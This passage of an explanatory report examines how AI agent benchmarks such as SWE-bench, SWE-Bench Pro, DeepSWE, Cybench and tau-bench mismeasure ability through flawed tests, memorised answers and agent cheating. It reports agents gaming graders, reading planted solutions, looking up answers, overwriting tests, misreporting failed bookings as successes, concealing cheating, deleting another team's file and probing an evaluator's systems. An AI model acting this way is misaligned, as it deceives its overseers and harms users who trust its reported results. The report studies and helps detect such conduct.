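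They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how developers report results. The task validity items cover whether evaluators clear away data left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and keep the environment from changing. The checklist also recommends investigating odd patterns. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. The outcome validity items depend on the type of grader. Test suites need human review and a measure of how much of the code they exercise, while graders that search for an answer in the agent's text must not accept a list of every possible answer.

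Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. These counts give each item the same weight, so the follow-up experiments are more informative about how much the flaws matter. The errors went in both directions:

- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers and not the shape or memory layout of the data. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
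- OSWorld has agents use real websites, and 13 of its 46 browser tasks broke when the sites changed. This understated one agent's success rate in that part of the benchmark by 28 points.
- SWE-Lancer let agents overwrite its test files, so an agent could in principle score 100% by cheating.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can attack websites with known weaknesses. In one kind of attack, the agent sends a database a command to pause and infers information from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, which appeared there even if the database never ran it. Fixing this removed an overestimate of 32.5 points.

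Developers have since applied the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses it to assess its own benchmark, in which agents try to improve on published scientific models, and identifies the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap. Such self-assessment is useful disclosure, but developers are likely to miss the same flaws they missed when building the benchmark.

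### SWE-bench Verified and the tests that rejected correct fixes

SWE-bench is the most closely examined case. Its first version, from 2023, used resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Each report was paired with the *pull request* (a proposed code change, usually with tests attached) that fixed the bug. The agent sees the report and the old code but not the tests, which check that the bug is gone and that other features still work.

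The developers had written those tests to check their own fix, so another programmer's correct fix might fail them. In August 2024, when the best agents scored 20%, OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve, so the benchmark was understating what models could do. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The research organisation Epoch AI was later confident that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

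That estimate was too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too *narrow* and required implementation details that the bug report did not mention. For example, one task for the code checker Pylint is to improve its handling of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that uses a different name fails at once. In 26 tasks, the tests were too *wide* and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single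 bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. Since the engineers did not audit the other 362, the flawed share of the whole benchmark is at least

82 / 500 = 16.4%

The true figure could be much higher. The audit was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed those tasks. An earlier study cited by Zhu and colleagues looked for such false passes and found that agents could pass 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct patch. These errors affected 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

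When OpenAI published its audit, the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. An agent that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%. The top agent could have solved anywhere from 77% of the other 418 tasks, if it passed all the flawed ones, to 97%, if it failed them all. Readers could therefore learn very little from an improvement of one or two points at that level.

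Scores then rose above 83.6%. R&D World (2026) reproduced figures from June that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, or 475 of 500 tasks. OpenAI had judged 82 of the tasks extremely difficult or impossible, so even if Fable 5 solved all 418 others, it must have passed at least 57 of those 82. The model could have guessed some function names from a project's conventions, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. The model may also have seen the answers.

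### Answers recalled from training

The SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public, and many companies train models on public code, so a model may have been trained on the solutions. OpenAI first noticed this problem in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task from the web framework Django required an `edit_only` parameter that the bug report did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

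To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 was given the solution and had 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

GPT-5 might have given the answer away through its questions, so a judge model checked the worst cases for this, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The experiment shows that the three models had seen some of the answers. It does not measure how many points this added to any model's score, because a model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway.

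Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. Suppose two agents both do correct work on 80% of tasks, and none of their incorrect work passes. One remembers the names the tests require, so 98% of its correct work passes, compared with only 85% of the other's. They score 78% and 68%, though they are equally good at fixing bugs.

Blind re-judging would reveal this difference, but not that the first agent had copied a correct fix from memory, because the patch is correct. To detect the copying, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as results on bugs that nobody had fixed before the model's training ended.

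### Would the maintainers accept the code?

OpenAI's audit looked mainly at why good work failed, while METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has looked at work that passes. Its first comparison, in *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a project could accept without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that patches that passed needed an average of 26 minutes of repair. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work might still have saved time.

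A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches from five models, covering 95 tasks from three projects. They knew that each patch had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or a model had written it.

METR also tested the reviewers by mixing in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so expert judgement is evidently an imperfect standard too. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Together these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have accepted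 their work on about 23%.

Not all of these rejections mean that the tests were wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code, and others for poor style. A badly written patch that works is a true pass if the goal is a working fix, but a false pass if the goal is code that a team can accept with little further work, as it is for the invoicing team. An evaluator has to choose the goal before the experts start, or the experts will apply different standards.

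The choice of grader can change how models rank. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete half the time. GPT-5 ranked ahead of Claude Opus 4 when tests judged the work (39 minutes against 35), but behind it when maintainers did (2 minutes against 4). METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the reversal could be noise. But it also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, which could cause such a reversal.

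METR found only 1 task out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted a patch that the grader had rejected. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed tasks, because the two measured different things. A flawed test rejects only some correct patches, and the maintainers also turned down working patches for their style. METR's sample was also small and not random.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The study is strong evidence that pass rates on SWE-bench Verified overstated how often these models' patches were ready to use, but weak evidence about the size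 of the gap today.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its 200 or more broken tasks

When OpenAI gave up on Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of longer tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

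OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the result as about 30%.

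The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws that the filter had missed. But their judgements of what was wrong overlapped with the automated categories in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

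Unlike the February audit, this one also looked for tests that were too lenient. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose tests that check too little of the requested feature as the most common problem, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. On Verified, nearly all the known flaws made tasks harder to pass, so one could calculate a ceiling on scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, some broken tasks reject good work and others accept bad work, so Fable 5's 80.3% could be too high or too low.

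Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, audited the tests in SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve estimated that the tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*.

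These figures show how a correction can go wrong. Read as b = 0.085 and a = 0.76, they imply that GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, had a true success rate of

(0.586 − 0.085) / (0.76 − 0.085) ≈ 74%

For Fable 5, the same calculation gives 106%, which is impossible. If only 76% of correct work passed, even a perfect agent would score 76%, and Fable 5 scored higher. The rates came from 30 tasks and from models available before Fable 5, and the judge may have made mistakes. Fable 5 may also have been better at guessing, remembering or finding what the tests required. Whatever the reason, the pooled error rates did not apply to Fable 5, so a buyer could not have used them to correct its score.

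### What has replaced them, and who has checked

OpenAI did not name a successor in July, but asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, partly because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reported that the change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. The choice of benchmark can therefore change which agent ranks higher, but this switch doesn't show which order is right, because the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work.

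DeepSWE has 113 tasks. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote its problems and tests using real projects but not existing fixes. This removes the main cause of narrow tests, and models had no public solutions to memorise when the benchmark appeared. It is now widely used. Anthropic reported a score of 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (LLM Reference, *DeepSWE 1.1*). Artificial Analysis (2026) combines DeepSWE with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, reproduced by Vellum, cover DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode.

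The evidence about these graders is thinner than the evidence against the old ones. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve's audit of DeepSWE found that the tests accepted 0.3% of wrong work and rejected 1.1% of correct work. If those rates are right, grading errors lower a score in the seventies by less than a point. But Datacurve audited its own product, with a model as the judge, in the week it was released, and developers have since had half a year to optimise against it. The other published figure also comes from a benchmark's developer. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that FrontierCode's false-pass rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

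Within days of DeepSWE's release, an outsider, Kim (2026), set out in *Auditing DeepSWE* to run every reference solution through its task's grader. This is a sensible minimum, but it tries only one correct answer per task. It would miss tests so narrow that they reject other correct solutions, and tests so lenient that they also accept a broken patch.

Even a few flawed tasks could matter at the top of the leaderboard. Vellum gives GPT-6 Astra 74.1% on DeepSWE and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.7%. Artificial Analysis found Sol ahead in its own runs, with 72% to Astra's 68%. Each of the 113 tasks is worth about 0.9 points, so three flawed tasks could move a score by up to 2.7 points. A random sample of 30 tasks would have a 39% chance of missing all three.

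## Testing whether a pass was earned

A buyer can misjudge an agent even when every patch is graded correctly. In the invoicing team's trial, agent A had 108 correct passes and agent B had 90. Fixes for all 200 bugs already exist in the company's records. Suppose A found and copied the engineers' fix in 28 of its correct passes, and B did so in 2. The copied patches work, so experts who judge them blind will rightly accept them. But next week's bugs will have no fix to copy, and without the copied patches, A has 80 correct passes and B has 88.

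To find out which fixes an agent copied, the team has to examine the trajectories.

### Copied answers and gamed graders

In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into two types in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the code. In *grader gaming*, a form of reward hacking, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring system. Solution contamination happens during the run, so it can affect even a benchmark released after the model's training ended.

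Experts can often detect grader gaming by inspecting the output, because the work is bad, but they usually can't detect solution contamination this way, because the work is good. Some grader gaming can't be detected from the final state either. On CVE-Bench, the agent must use a server's known weakness to cause a particular effect. CAISI found that several models had caused the effect by other means, which left the server in exactly the state the grader was checking for.

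### A procedure that ends with two scores

The evaluator should start by writing down the rules. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends telling the agent every rule that the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others. CAISI's own instructions for Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string, were too loose because they didn't forbid looking up published solutions. On CVE-Bench, its instructions forbade looking up any further information about the weakness, which was too strict because a human researcher would often download the software's source code and study it. Such a rule makes an agent that obeys it look less capable than it would be in real work.

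Where possible, the evaluator should also remove the shortcut. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks used to test the models were open to some form of cheating. The developer removed leaked solutions from the affected test environments, then had a model and people review the runs for any remaining cheating.

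During the runs, the evaluator saves the whole trajectory, including every tool call and response, along with the grader's records. *BenchShield* (2026) found that ordinary logs rarely show whether an attempted shortcut affected the score.

Reading every trajectory by hand is seldom practical. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several language models review each trajectory. The models receive the intended solution and a list of behaviours to look for, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model rates its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported findings with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that no model flagged.

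The evaluator can then score the runs again. If an agent has C clean passes and U unearned ones in N runs,

pass rate = (C + U) / N

solve rate = C / N

The term *solve rate* comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode. Publishing both rates lets readers see how much of the score depends on the reviewers' decisions, and publishing the trajectories lets them check those decisions. The SWE-bench leaderboard hosts its entrants' trajectories, so when users discovered that agents could see later versions of the code, outsiders could assess how much this had affected the results.

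The solve rate tends to understate ability, because an agent that took a shortcut on a task might have solved it anyway. In the invoicing trial, A would have produced between 80 and 108 correct passes without copying, and B between 88 and 90. The team therefore doesn't know which agent is better. It could find out by rerunning the 30 affected tasks without access to the old fixes.

### How often agents cheat

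CAISI found successful solution contamination in 0.3% of its Cybench records and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified records. It found successful grader gaming in 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified records and 4.8% of those from its internal version of CVE-Bench. These rates are averages over several models, and they are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. All the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which did it on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1% of its runs. The CVE-Bench rate is partly due to a few faulty tasks, in which several models found a loophole.

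Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the hidden string without solving the puzzle, and no guess succeeded.

In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that all five models it examined in cybersecurity tests sometimes attempted to cheat. AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, and it counted attempts whether or not they worked. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter a great deal. AISI used a model to find the attempts and treats its rates as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them, though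 no reviewer could guarantee that.

Dreadnode's study, also from July, found far more. It ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty, under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 trajectories. A language model read each trajectory, and a separate program searched for suspicious patterns. The language model reviewed the cases where they disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The study then excluded 23 runs, mostly because the model had stopped without trying.

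| Instruction about cheating | Pass rate | Solve rate | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Solve the task legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Cheating means automatic failure, with a list of banned actions | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Without an instruction against cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating, and 21 of the 22 models attempted it. Only two of GPT-5.4's ten passes were clean. The instructions helped a good deal with no downside, but even under the strictest one, eight models had passes that involved cheating. The instructions worked better against some shortcuts than others. Runs with web searches for solutions fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent looked for the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20.

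The rise in the solve rate from 26.1% to 36.0% suggests that many agents had been looking up answers they could have worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes without an instruction to 20 with the milder one, while GPT-5.5 went from 15 to 17. A buyer who removed the unearned passes from the first set of runs would have ranked Opus 4.8 far below GPT-5.5, though it was probably at least as capable. Dreadnode ran each combination only once and warns that differences of four puzzles or fewer could be chance, so the gap between 20 and 17 doesn't show which model is better.

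### Why the rates differ so widely

The percentages in the reports are based on different counts and totals. CAISI's 0.3% is the share of all Cybench runs in which cheating led to a solution. Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes, and its 33.0% includes failed attempts. Dreadnode's most comparable figure is 78 of 506 runs, or 15.4%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's.

Part of the remaining gap comes from what each group counted. Dreadnode counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if it found nothing useful, while CAISI counted only cheating that produced the solution. Dreadnode also gave its agents dedicated web search tools, while CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through general coding tools. Dreadnode's models were also newer, and CAISI found successful lookups on Cybench only by o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most recent and capable models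 it had tested.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may also have found less cheating because their instructions already discouraged it. That can't explain the gap with CAISI's audit, because CAISI's Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up solutions either. The two audits differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Cheating rates also depend on the kind of task, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's finding that leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30% on research engineering tasks. They also cite the BenchJack audit, which found that an agent could get near-perfect scores on most of ten prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

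### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: 11 hours or over 270

An evaluator who finds cheating still has to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent has 50 clean passes, 20 unearned passes and 30 failures in 100 runs. Its score is 50% if the unearned passes count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If the evaluator discards them, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

The choice can matter much more for other measures, such as METR's *50% time horizon*. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people ten hours, however long the model itself takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then records how often the model succeeds at each task and calculates the task length at which success falls to 50%.

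When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent harness. The result depended on the counting rule:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

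The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which Dreadnode's results suggest is often wrong. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. It would also inflate the score of an agent that cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. For a buyer who would reject cheated work, the 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three, provided that the published result includes the other two.

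OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions. The finding was also unflattering to OpenAI. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its own system card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

### Planting a shortcut

Reviewers might miss an agent's cheating or disagree about whether it happened. An evaluator can avoid both problems by planting a shortcut and automatically recording whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in 21 text-based games and found that most models took the shortcuts more often as the games became harder. In one experiment with ten games in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

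*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. It left the reference solution and the tests where the agent could find them, and a monitor recorded any access. With no instruction about shortcuts, the five models opened these files in 23% to 48% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but the rate for the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. When the instructions named the forbidden folder, three models stopped entirely, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened it in 16.3% of runs.

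The general warning is the most realistic case, because an evaluator who knew where a leak was would remove it. The rates are lower bounds on cheating as a whole, since the monitor covers only the planted files, but they may also include runs in which an agent opened a file and didn't use it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) counts a shortcut only if it affects the work the agent submits.

Tests of this kind can rank models differently. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task's instructions, but on no more than 2% in *EvilGenie* (2025). GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the opportunity and incentive to cheat.

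The security company Gray Swan launched the broadest comparison of current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 private scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the tracker has 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Figures for some models come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

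| Model | Average share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

The spread is so large that the choice of model clearly matters, although the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably doesn't. Gray Swan's definition is also wider than CAISI's, because it includes agents that overstep a boundary during ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate here suggests that an agent generally behaves well, but it can't show that the agent earned a particular pass on another benchmark. An agent that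 recognises a test might also behave better than it would in real work.

### What reviewers miss

To judge particular passes, an evaluator still has to review trajectories, and reviewers make mistakes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes HackBench, which researchers at Meta built to measure how well language models find cheating in long records. It contains 169 trajectories of agents doing machine-learning research. In 41 of them, the agent cheated of its own accord. In the other 128, the researchers had a model insert cheating into the record and adjust the later steps to match. The reviewer must identify which commands were part of the cheating, and the median trajectory has only one such command out of 264.

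*Precision* is the share of the commands a reviewer flags that really are cheating, and *recall* is the share of the cheating commands that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Li and colleagues calculated all three for each trajectory and then averaged them. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the eight reviewers, with an average F1 of 64.9%, precision of 69.7% and recall of 72.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same recall (68.6%), but its precision was only 54.8%. GLM-5.2 was the weakest, with an F1 of 32.3%.

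These scores may understate how well reviewers would do at re-scoring, which only requires knowing that a run contains cheating and that the cheating produced the pass. A reviewer that finds only one of four offending commands has still flagged the run. But HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't measure how often a reviewer would wrongly flag one as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol also searched for HackBench's naturally occurring cases, and it may have missed the ones that are hardest for a model to notice.

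False accusations matter most when cheating is rare. *EvilGenie* reports that GPT-5, acting as a judge, missed 16.7% of cheating and wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs. For METR's more complex tasks, the paper cites the same miss rate and a false alarm rate of 4.6%. If 10 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, a reviewer with the error rates cited for METR's tasks would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 46 honest runs, so 85% of its flags would be false. If 330 of the runs involved cheating, 90% of its flags would be correct. An evaluator who expects little cheating therefore needs people to check each flagged run before removing its pass.

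Checking the flags doesn't reveal the cases that the reviewer missed. In Dreadnode's study, the model that read the trajectories missed more when they ran to over 100 messages, so the company added a program to search for known patterns. The program can't recognise a new kind of shortcut, but it searches the end of a long trajectory as thoroughly as the start. People can also read a random sample of the unflagged passes, just as the invoicing team's engineers checked a sample of the test suite's verdicts.

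Asking an agent whether it cheated is easy but unreliable. The models that AISI tested did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. It often left out the cheating, and in some cases the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. An agent's failure to admit cheating is therefore very weak evidence that it earned its pass. An admission is still useful. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

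### Right result, broken procedure

An agent can reach the correct final state without any shortcut and still do the job unacceptably. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*. They studied the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, whose grader mainly checks the database. A booking can be correct in the database even though the agent invented a rule, misreported a price or ignored what the customer had asked for.

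Cao and colleagues used six conditions as a *gate*, meaning that a run had to meet all of them to count as a success. Four concern the agent's integrity. It must follow the company's policy, describe that policy accurately, report data accurately and have done what it says it did. The other two require it to respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

| Model | Retail: success rate | Retail: after the gate | Airline: success rate | Airline: after the gate |
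|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed the gate, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, applying the gate moved Mistral-Large-3 from above Kimi-K2-Thinking to below it. Consistency fell even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

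GPT-5 was also the judge, so it assessed its own work along with its competitors'. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that it had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts. This is good evidence that the violations it marked were real, but the check doesn't measure how many violations it missed or whether it missed more in its own work.

The gate also treats every violation as equally serious, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The same problem affects *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which examined 58 runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found a violation in 48 of them (83%). The most common violation across all the runs it studied was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same step, which broke the rules but would bother few customers. A company that wants to use such a gate should first decide which violations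 would make it reject the work.

### When the shortcut is fair

Some of what evaluators call cheating is an agent's reasonable reading of an unclear task. Dreadnode's first instructions did not forbid web searches, and the agents had search tools. Of the 167 cases of cheating in those runs, 161 involved a web search. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, the notice beside the planted files explained what they were for, but its published text does not forbid reading them. AISI does not necessarily mean intent to deceive when it uses the word "cheating", and accepts that some models may have misunderstood what it allowed.

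The task itself may also be flawed. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the puzzle impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually attempted to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI's mistake doesn't excuse the attempt. The model should have reported that the task could not be done.

At work, some of these shortcuts are good practice. A programmer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix if the licence permits, and an agent that spends an hour recreating it is less useful. Whether the agent earned its pass this way depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Such a pass is fair evidence that the agent can deliver a working patch when a fix is already available. Grader gaming can't be justified in the same way, because a company gains nothing from a patch that only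 satisfies the tests.

The invoicing team cares about both abilities. It could run the trial once with access to the company's old fixes and once without, telling the agents each time which sources they may use. The first score would measure how well each agent uses what the company already knows, and the second how well it handles a problem nobody has solved before.

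## When the grader is itself a model

The invoicing team can test whether a patch works, but no test suite covers whether the agent explained the change clearly. Much of what agents produce, such as research reports and medical advice, can be good or bad in more ways than a script can check. Evaluators therefore often use a *model judge*, a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict.

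Evaluators also use model judges where a right answer exists but checking it takes a lot of work or is risky. Each new task may need its own checking script, and on a live booking system, an evaluator can't issue a real refund just to grade an agent.

### What the judge sees

Some judges receive only the final answer, while others receive the whole trajectory. Many also receive a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes a verdict easier to inspect, but it adds no evidence about what the agent did. To get that evidence, the judge needs access to the environment, for example to look up a booking in the database.

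*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) tested judges on 931 recorded runs of phone-operating agents that people had labelled as successes or failures. Judges that saw up to 48 screenshots were 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than judges that saw only the last one. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, so the last screenshot didn't show the folder. More screenshots don't always help. In another run, the agent typed a note but never saved it, and judges passed the run because the text was on the screen.

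### Credit for a confident account

*Over-crediting* means passing a failed run because the agent's account of it sounds successful. In one airline task from τ-bench, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up. The agent told the customer it had booked the flight, and a judge with a generic rubric passed the run.

This case comes from Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They measure over-crediting with the *false-pass rate*, the share of failed runs that the judge passes. This is the quantity b from the invoicing trial. They compared a generic rubric with a learned one on 62 runs whose true outcomes they knew from the database:

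| True outcome | Runs | Passed with the generic rubric | Passed with the learned rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Failure | 52 | 9 | 6 |

false-pass rate, generic rubric = 9 / 52 ≈ 17.3%

false-pass rate, learned rubric = 6 / 52 ≈ 11.5%

The paper's abstract describes this as over-crediting "roughly half as often", but the reduction is one third. Although the judge's false-pass rate was 17.3%, failures were so much more common than successes that 9 of its 11 passes were false.

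### A rubric learned from known outcomes

RubricForge, a method by Quinn and colleagues, starts with the generic rubric, which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, uses to grade a few of 85 training runs. The method collects the runs that this judge got wrong and shows them, with their true outcomes, to a model that rewrites the rubric. That model is told to describe evidence that anyone reading the run could see, such as a failed order lookup. The method then tests the candidate rubrics on 26 other runs and keeps the best one unchanged for the final test on new tasks.

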